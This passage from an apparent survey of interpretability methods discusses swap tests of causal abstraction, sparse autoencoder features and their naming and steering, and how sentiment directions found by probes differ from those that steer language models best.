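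They also argue that testing a direction by removing the part that does not affect the output rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that h3 carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Swapping along the second part alone, from the run on 5 into the run on 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 would look like an illusion by this test.

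The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the part that remains shorter than the direction it came from. If we stretch it back to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and h3 passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because stretching what remains of either direction gives the same vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5. Without stretching, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and does better than h3. So the reply is right that this test can't define which directions are genuine, at least in such a small network.

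Makelov and colleagues say that the labels in their example are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the misleading direction and h3. They think real models are different because the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as the layer 8 block and the residual stream. This seems reasonable for GPT-2, where swapping the whole block and the earlier study of the task both support the same conclusion as the test.

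Wu and colleagues point out that the direction in the block changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they would count as a failure to find the variable. A model can lose much of its preference without changing its answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half its preference but still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often share a signal, so three components that each removed half the preference would together change the answer.

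Makelov and colleagues also experimented on a larger GPT-2, where a swap could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again depended on the unread part of the direction. However, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and the reply points out that such a direction could simply mean "give the source's answer".

The GPT-2 results are therefore a reason for caution about small effects, but they don't undermine Alpaca's 86–90% accuracy. The three-unit network shows that high accuracy could be misleading in principle. Liu and Chen planted misleading pathways in four language models and showed that a trained search will use one if it is available.

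### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, though nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, that arbitrarily complicated maps can match any network to any algorithm, shows why some such limit is needed. Its proof assumes that

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can
- every layer gives different inputs different activations
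- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the steps of the algorithm can be laid out in order along the network's layers
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation vector, the map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can output an activation that the later layers will turn into the required answer. The network only has to retain a record of its input and be able to produce each output.

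The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, but Sutter and colleagues found good matches for those too. Pythia language models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned to pick the right name in sentences like the ones about Mary and John, yet flexible maps could align them with an algorithm that does. For the 410-million-parameter model, a flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations scored well only once the model could do the task.

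That last result suggests that restricting the map makes the test somewhat informative again. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* includes this restriction in its definition, so a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps. Choosing the class is difficult. If it is too narrow, the search misses variables that the network has, and if it is too broad, the map computes the variables instead of the network. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it.

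Another restriction is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it had low accuracy, so it had learned about particular names. Alpaca's rotations passed tests of this kind. But the direction in GPT-2's layer 8 block also kept its effect on new names and wording, so passing such a test doesn't rule out a dormant pathway.

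### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that requiring the map to be linear does not solve the problem. Suppose that one unit, g, is −2 after "the man" and 2 after "the woman", and no later part of the model uses it. Another unit, n, is −1 after a singular subject and 1 after a plural one, and the model writes "are" when n is positive. For "the man next to the counter", (g, n) is (−2, −1). Replacing the component along (1, 1)/√2 with its value from the same sentence about a woman changes (g, n) to (0, 1). The model then writes "are", so it looks as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural.

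As in the three-unit network, the swap takes its information from one direction and produces its effect through another. But the model uses n in every sentence, and the swap leaves n at an ordinary value, so a check for normally inactive directions would miss the problem.

The gender algorithm is easy to reject, since it predicts that the model should write "the woman are". A wrong algorithm that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs would be harder to reject. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such spurious variables in trained language models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a real variable must pass the swap test, but that passing does not prove a variable is real.

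### What a high swap accuracy supports

Even without spurious pathways, several algorithms can score 100% on the same network. Suppose an addition network keeps its three digits in separate units, h = (x, y, z), and adds them all in the last layer. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) replaces the sum of the first two units and keeps their difference. The units become (4, 5, 3) and the output is 12, as the hypothesis about S requires. The same swap gives the required output for every pair of inputs. But swapping along (0, 1, 1)/√2 matches an algorithm that adds y and z first just as well, and swapping along (1, 0, 1)/√2 matches one that adds x and z first.

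The swaps show that the output depends on x + y, but they don't show that the network adds x and y before it adds z, because it adds all three at once. To show that a network adds x and y first, a researcher would need to find a layer where x + y is still represented but x and y can no longer be swapped separately. Geiger and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence when they tried to split their variables into smaller ones.

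High swap accuracy therefore supports the claim that changing this part of the state changes the output as changing the proposed variable would, but only for the location, class of maps and range of inputs tested. It favours that variable over alternatives that predict different outputs on the tested pairs, but does little to rule out alternatives that predict the same outputs or that nobody considered. For Alpaca, the swaps favour comparisons with the bounds over a midpoint or a stored range. They don't show whether Alpaca stores two yes-or-no answers or something more detailed from which later layers compute them.

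## Sparse autoencoder features: what activates them and what they change

Swap experiments can test only variables that researchers have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies variables to test without requiring researchers to guess them first. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of directions from a long list. Researchers call each direction a feature, and many features are easy to name. They usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, but the name can be a poor guide to how the feature affects the model's output, which is often what they want to know.

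### Training a sparse autoencoder

According to the superposition hypothesis, single units often respond to unrelated things because a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept has its own direction, and these directions are almost at right angles, so concepts interfere only slightly as long as few are active at once. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover these directions.

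Its first layer, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature from the model's activation vector x:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i)

Its second layer, the decoder, gives each feature a direction d_i of length 1 and tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum:

x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Training adjusts both layers, including the constants b_i and c, to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations, so that most features stay at zero on most inputs. Suppose x = (3, 4), c = 0, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild x exactly with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using the third feature alone. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only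 the K largest activations.

The standard training loss for a sparse autoencoder combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, and neither term depends on concepts or on the model's output. Training favors features that help reconstruct activations with few features active at once, so researchers need further evidence to show that a feature matches a concept or that the model uses it.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, though roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

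### How a feature gets its name

A person can name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts and write a description. A second model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and researchers score the description by how well the model predicts.

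Scores depend a lot on the choice of test texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen fragments than on a mix that included those that activated the feature most strongly, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

The strongest activations of a well-known feature in Claude were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model grade about 1,000 activating texts, and it judged that all the strongly activating ones fit this description. The feature also had the highest average activation of any feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the SAE was trained only on text. These checks rule out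 the most obvious confound, that the feature responds only to the English words "Golden Gate Bridge".

Weaker activations were less specific and also occurred in response to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that at the feature's median activation, the grader found the text irrelevant to the bridge. Its author estimates by eye that the strong activations the feature is named for make up less than 10% of the total. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that very weak activations probably mean little and that the largest ones affect the model most. That is a reasonable defence of using the feature to steer the model, but it is less helpful for a detector that flags text whenever the feature is active.

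These tests also provide little evidence about how often the feature fails to activate when a text mentions the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring this and offered the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check. The activating examples therefore support the claim that the feature detects the Golden Gate Bridge when it activates strongly, but it misses an unknown number of mentions.

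### What happens when researchers turn a feature up

To study how the feature affects the output, Templeton and colleagues clamped it, meaning they held it at a chosen value while the model ran. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum natural activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* likewise reports that the model's responses began to focus on the bridge.

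Clamping is a form of steering, and this result is good evidence that the direction pushes the output towards the concept it is named for. Templeton and colleagues call such results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses its features. That claim is too strong for the bridge feature, because no natural text produces an activation ten times the maximum, and the feature was inactive in these conversations until the researchers intervened. To find out whether Claude relies on the feature when answering ordinary questions about San Francisco, someone would have to remove it while Claude answers them.

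The evidence is better for two features related to computer code. One was active on misspelled variable names in three programming languages and on other mistakes, such as dividing by zero, but not on a misspelled word in English prose. Templeton and colleagues noted that this showed only that the feature responded to bugs, and then clamped the feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. With the feature set to three times its maximum activation, Claude produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, Claude responded to code with a real bug by giving the output that the corrected code would have produced.

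The other feature was active on functions that add numbers, including one that only calls another function that adds. When the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum, Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, answered 3, and explained that the function returns the sum. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce exactly that answer. The feature was also among the ten with the largest estimated contribution when Claude ran code that really did add, which is evidence about what the feature does when it isn't clamped. All these clamping results come from individual prompts, so they don't show how reliably the features work.

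### Input features and output features

*AxBench* (2025) tested steering on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts, and found that SAE features did badly. Each method was used to make Google's Gemma-2 models include a given concept in answers to unrelated requests. A language model graded each answer on whether it contained the concept, was fluent and followed the request. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.07, while steering with SAE features scored 0.19 at one layer and 0.14 at another. Even adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored higher than SAE features.

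Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that much of the problem lay in choosing features by what activates them. For each feature, they first listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output layer. They then computed two scores:

- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list.
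- The output score measures how much turning up the feature promotes the listed tokens after the neutral words "In my experience,". It is the increase in (1 − r/V) × p, where p and r are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked listed token and V is the size of the vocabulary.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

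A feature with a clear name may not be useful for steering. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect on a sentence that began "She saw a". Turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list contained only forms of the word "hair". At the right strength, it made the model write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

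Steering with the "primary" feature fails, but the model may well use the feature. If it records the current word and later layers use that record, turning it up should produce "school". The few features with high scores on both measures often behaved similarly. For example, turning up one whose list began with "contact" produced "lenses".

A feature can have a low input score even if something recognizable activates it. The score measures the overlap between the words that activate a feature and the words it promotes, so a feature that was reliably active just before the word "hair" would score 0 despite being an excellent detector of contexts that call for that word.

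Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The table compares the results on Gemma-2-9B. LoRA fine-tunes the model on examples of the concept, and ReFT-r1 learns a direction from such examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
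| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as two- to threefold, which is roughly right compared with the published scores. But filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered rerun. About three quarters of the improvement over the published score at layer 31 was already present in that rerun. They suggest the rerun may have scored higher than the published results because it used different requests or because the grading model is unstable.

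The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, whereas the other methods had to attempt every concept. So filtering helps a user decide which features to trust, but it doesn't provide a working feature for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) came close to LoRA's score by using labelled data to select and name the features. Their result makes it less likely that SAEs lack useful directions, but their method gives up the advantage of not needing labels.

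### Removing one feature in many contexts

Even a feature that affects the output may not affect it in the same way each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this with three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their procedure for one feature was:

1. Find up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active.
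2. In each context, replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it and record the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token.
3. Set the feature to zero in the reconstruction, run the rest of the model again, and subtract the first set of logits from the second.
4. Compare the resulting changes across contexts.

Hoang and colleagues call the collection of changes an effect cloud. If removing a feature always lowered the score of "France" and changed nothing else, every change would point in the same direction. If removing it lowered only "apple" in one context and only "car" in another, those two changes would be at right angles. Each feature has a fixed direction, so step 3 always moves the activation along the same line. Differences in the direction of the effect therefore come from later layers.

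The researchers compared two groups of features, named after programming terms. Value-like features carry a fact, and the researchers chose ones that play a role in changing which country the model assigns to a city. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. The researchers chose ones that were active on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying a word from an earlier random sequence, applying a made-up rule, or translating a word.

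In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the pointer-like features as a group did more damage than removing matched features. In one task, the model had to look up a label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. Removing nine pointer-like features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples the model had previously got right, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

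Yet hardly any feature in either group had a consistent effect on the logits:

| Group | Features analysed | One direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% | 85.8% |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% | 61.5% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% | 69.2% |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 1.3% | 97.5% |

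The 239 pointer-like cases include some features more than once, because a feature could qualify in several tasks. Of these cases, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested. The value-like features more often affected only a few dimensions, but only 25 of 10,632 pushed the logits in one consistent direction.

A feature can therefore have a clear name and contribute to the model's answers without reliably controlling any particular output. The model could still be using such features, since a feature for copying should affect "apple" when the model is copying "apple" and "car" when it is copying "car". A better test of its role would be whether each removal lowers the score of the word being copied, and we can't tell this from the shape of the cloud alone. The results count more against the model's use of value-like features, since one might expect a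 feature for France to have much the same effect every time.

One possible explanation is that some concepts don't correspond to single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a Llama model arranges concepts such as ages, colours and days of the week along curves or curved surfaces. Moving activations from the Wednesday average towards the Thursday average changed the model's predictions smoothly. SAEs often split such a curve among many features, each covering a short stretch. Turning up one of them would push the activation off the curve, and its top examples would suggest a narrower concept than the one the model has. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason earlier attempts at steering failed, but it wouldn't explain every inconsistent effect.

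### Good scores from random networks and random directions

A high label score is not good evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labeled 100 features per SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens in new texts activated the feature.

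In the largest model, the AUROC curves for trained and random networks overlapped. The curves were farther apart in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the labels then performed little better than chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they usually give the same word similar activations wherever it appears. An SAE can then find a direction for that word, and a label can describe the feature accurately even though training had nothing to do with it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The Golden Gate feature's response to many languages and to photographs is therefore much more informative than a label score, because we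 wouldn't expect a random network to give those inputs similar activations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. In their mildest version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In two stricter versions, they froze either the decoder directions or the encoder directions completely. The mild version almost matched an ordinary SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

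| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The term "near random" overstates how close these directions stay to their random starting points. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that training favours. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about ±0.02, so the mild restriction leaves a lot of room to learn. The strict versions did clearly worse, explaining about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7.

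However, predicting a concept from one feature worked nearly as well when the directions were completely frozen. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them the most frequently active ones. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

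### Using features to find hypotheses

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends SAEs as a way to discover concepts, while accepting that simpler methods often work better when a researcher already knows which concept to detect or steer towards. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the original activations. But the simpler methods need somebody to name the concept first, while an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody had considered.

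One example is a study of which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. Each name became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. Anyone can test that hypothesis by labeling which headlines cover the subject and comparing their clicks with those of other headlines. This test doesn't use the feature, so the result doesn't depend on whether the feature detected the subject reliably. The approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model for ideas.

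Hypotheses about a model's own computation also need to be tested by intervention. Peng and colleagues describe a model writing a couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The original researchers then tested this hypothesis by intervening on the model.

This defence seems right, and the results from random baselines don't undermine it, since a hypothesis can be correct wherever it came from. But it doesn't justify concluding that a model lacks a concept because an SAE has no feature for it. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the published lists of safety-related features from Claude's smallest and largest SAEs and found that only 7 of the 22 features from the smallest had counterparts in the largest. The lists may well be incomplete,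 as one reader replied. Even so, an SAE may lack a feature for deception because of how it divided up the activations, and the model could still represent deception.

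## Sentiment directions: reading a concept and steering with it

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can work from labelled examples, without needing a dictionary of features. They can use the examples to compute a direction for reading the concept from activations, as a linear probe does, or for steering the output towards it. Researchers often use the same direction for both, and often treat successful steering as proof that the model represents the concept. Work on sentiment shows problems with both practices.

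### Five methods for finding one direction

Radford and colleagues had found sentiment in a single unit of an LSTM. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for it in transformers, where it was spread over many units. They filled a template with positive or negative words to make short reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". They then recorded the activations at the adjective and computed a direction by five methods:

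- the average activation on positive adjectives minus the average on negative ones (the mean difference)
- the weights of a linear probe
- the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most
- the line between the centres of two clusters that an algorithm called k-means finds without labels
- distributed alignment search.

In GPT-2's first layer, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Tigges and colleagues took them to be noisy estimates of a single direction. But all five methods used the same adjectives, so any confound in those adjectives would affect all five directions.

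Negation provides a better test. In phrases like "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" is negative but the phrase is not. Across 27 such examples, the negated word's position along the sentiment direction flipped between GPT-2's first and tenth layers in 78–100% of cases, depending on the method. The direction therefore represents more than the emotional tone of single words.

To test whether Pythia-1.4B uses the direction, the researchers swapped only the component along it between positive and negative texts. They fitted the directions on the template but also tested them on real film reviews. The table gives the best result from any layer.

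| Method | Answers flipped, template | Answers flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search probably did best because it is the only method that trains the direction to change the output. Tigges and colleagues warn that the method may overfit or push activations outside their normal range.

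They then removed the direction from Pythia-2.8B, at every token and every layer, while the model classified real reviews it had previously got right. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 percentage points it had above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total drop. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average activation lowered it by 19 points. So the model seems to store a summary of the preceding phrase at the comma, and almost everything in it that matters for this task lies along the sentiment direction.

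This is good evidence that Pythia uses the direction to classify film reviews. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks, because swapping along even the best direction flipped only about half of the answers on real reviews. Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or just the main component of several more specific ones.

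### Why the best probe can point the wrong way

The best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Suppose a layer has two units. The average activation is (0, 0) on negative reviews and (1, 0) on positive ones, so the class means differ by (1, 0). Both units also vary for reasons unrelated to sentiment, such as review length. This noise has variance 1 in each unit and a correlation of 0.8 between them.

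The second unit, h2, has the same average in both classes, so it contains no information about sentiment on its own. But it does help to estimate the noise in h1. If h2 is 1, the noise in h1 is 0.8 on average, so a probe can subtract it:

score = h1 − 0.8h2

The classes are still 1 apart on this score, but the variance of the noise has fallen from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. With equally common classes and normally distributed noise, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. No linear probe can do better, because the best one is

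w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.8)/0.36

where Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. A researcher who took these weights as a map of where the network keeps sentiment would wrongly include h2.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. In one example, the first sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives them weights of equal size. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

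Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the direction in which the data vary with the signal a pattern. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σ_x w, where Σ_x is the covariance of all the data, including the difference between the classes. In the two-unit example, with equally common classes, this gives

(1.25 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8) = (0.61, 0)

which is the direction of the mean difference again.

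The better direction for steering depends on how the later layers use h1 and h2, so only an experiment on the model can show which is better. Adding the mean difference, (1, 0), to the average negative review gives exactly the average positive one, while adding the probe direction, (1, −0.8), gives h2 an unusually low value. If the later layers read only h1, both vectors raise the output by 1, and the probe direction also disturbs h2 for no benefit. If they compute h1 − 0.8h2, as the probe does, adding the probe direction raises the result by 1.64, while adding the mean difference raises it by only 1.

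### Comparing reading and steering in three models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared a whole family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ makes the direction correct less for noise. In the two-unit example, w_λ is proportional to (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)). This is the best probe when λ is 0, (1, −0.4) when λ is 1, and almost exactly the mean difference when λ is 100. In real models, there are too few examples to invert Σ, so λ must be greater than 0. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average variance of the noise per dimension.

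They scored reading by AUROC on new texts. To measure steering for sentiment, they gave the models the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering raised the odds of eight positive words over eight negative ones. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the true answer to a question relative to the best false one.

A hard enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output, so comparing directions at the same strength could favor the most disruptive one. To keep the disruption equal, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each push until it changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same average amount.

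In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best near λ = τ, where AUROC was 0.96–0.98. At the mean difference, AUROC fell to 0.60–0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference. The last two columns of the table show the effect of the direction that steered best, divided by the effect of the mean difference. That direction was chosen on one half of the test data and tested on the other.

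| Concept and model | Reads best at λ | Steers best at λ | Gain over mean difference | Gain with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.27 | 0.99 |

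Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and the separation between reading and steering held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference barely steered. Their rule allowed the best ranges for reading and steering to overlap, but they did not overlap in 55 of the 59 cases. The separation also held when they rotated activations towards the direction instead of adding the direction to them, though the rotation was too weak to compare for sentiment in Llama and Qwen.

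The exact location of the best steering direction is much less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. But Sadeghi and Becker had computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness, Gemma's gain of 1.87 mainly reflects the mean difference's weaker effect, which fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the prompt changed.

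The results support their advice to check how well a probe direction steers before reusing it for steering. They don't show that the mean difference is always the best choice, and they cover only directions computed from this formula, not probes trained in the usual way.

In other experiments, directions that separated cases well did not always steer the model well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a Llama model follows, such as whether to write JSON or plain text. The direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 for steering, while the average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, scored 0.530. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe could predict whether a model would answer correctly, but none of seven ways of choosing a steering direction consistently improved its answers.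 The evaluations were small, and one had only 12 test tasks.

### Moving directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction from one model works in another. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A steering vector is a change in activation, so the map converts it directly. A probe takes activations as input, so using Llama's probe on Qwen means converting Qwen's activations into Llama's and then applying the probe.

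Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probe kept. This suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the two percentages measure different things. AUROC can't exceed 1, which hides some of the probes' losses. On a measure of class separation without this ceiling, probes kept 65–79%, which was still a larger share than the mean differences kept in 9 of 12 cases.

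Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also fitted the sentiment and truthfulness texts worse than they fitted neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than differences between the models.

### What a successful push leaves open

Suppose that adding a direction makes a model write more positive reviews. Adding it might raise a sentiment variable in the model. But the direction might also mix sentiment with something else, promote words like "great" without changing any assessment, or put the model into a state it never normally enters.

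Mixing is hard to avoid because a mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can separate them. Sadeghi and Becker's third concept, "unknown", shows how mixing can happen. They compared trivia questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts with questions it answered correctly at least once. For 68–92% of the questions in the first group, the model had replied that it didn't know.

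Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer 18–44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers varied, but only 2–5 points more often where they kept repeating the same wrong answer. The direction may represent a lack of knowledge, but a direction for "about to say I don't know" could have the same effect.

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to control for such differences. They used 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, and had GPT-4o write a positive and a negative version of each in four tones and for four audiences. For each pair, they subtracted the negative version's activation from the positive version's.

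Averaged over many pairs, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction regardless of tone or audience, with typical cosines of 0.95–0.98. But that direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference. Du and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't capture sentiment. The low percentage alone isn't enough to support this, because two texts with opposite verdicts also differ in wording, and averaging removes much of the effect of wording.

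Their better evidence is that the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. When they steered Llama with the tone components, judges in blind comparisons chose the steered text as the better match for the intended tone 92.8% of the time, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment. So a vector computed only from casual reviews would probably contain some casualness as well as sentiment.

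Even without mixing, steering can't identify a unique direction, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argued. When they added random vectors at right angles to their steering vectors, the output usually changed little. Sentiment fits their argument less well than most traits. In a test with 50 random vectors per model, sentiment shifted by an average of 0.27–0.29 standard deviations, above the 0.2 they treat as negligible.

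### Pushes outside the normal range

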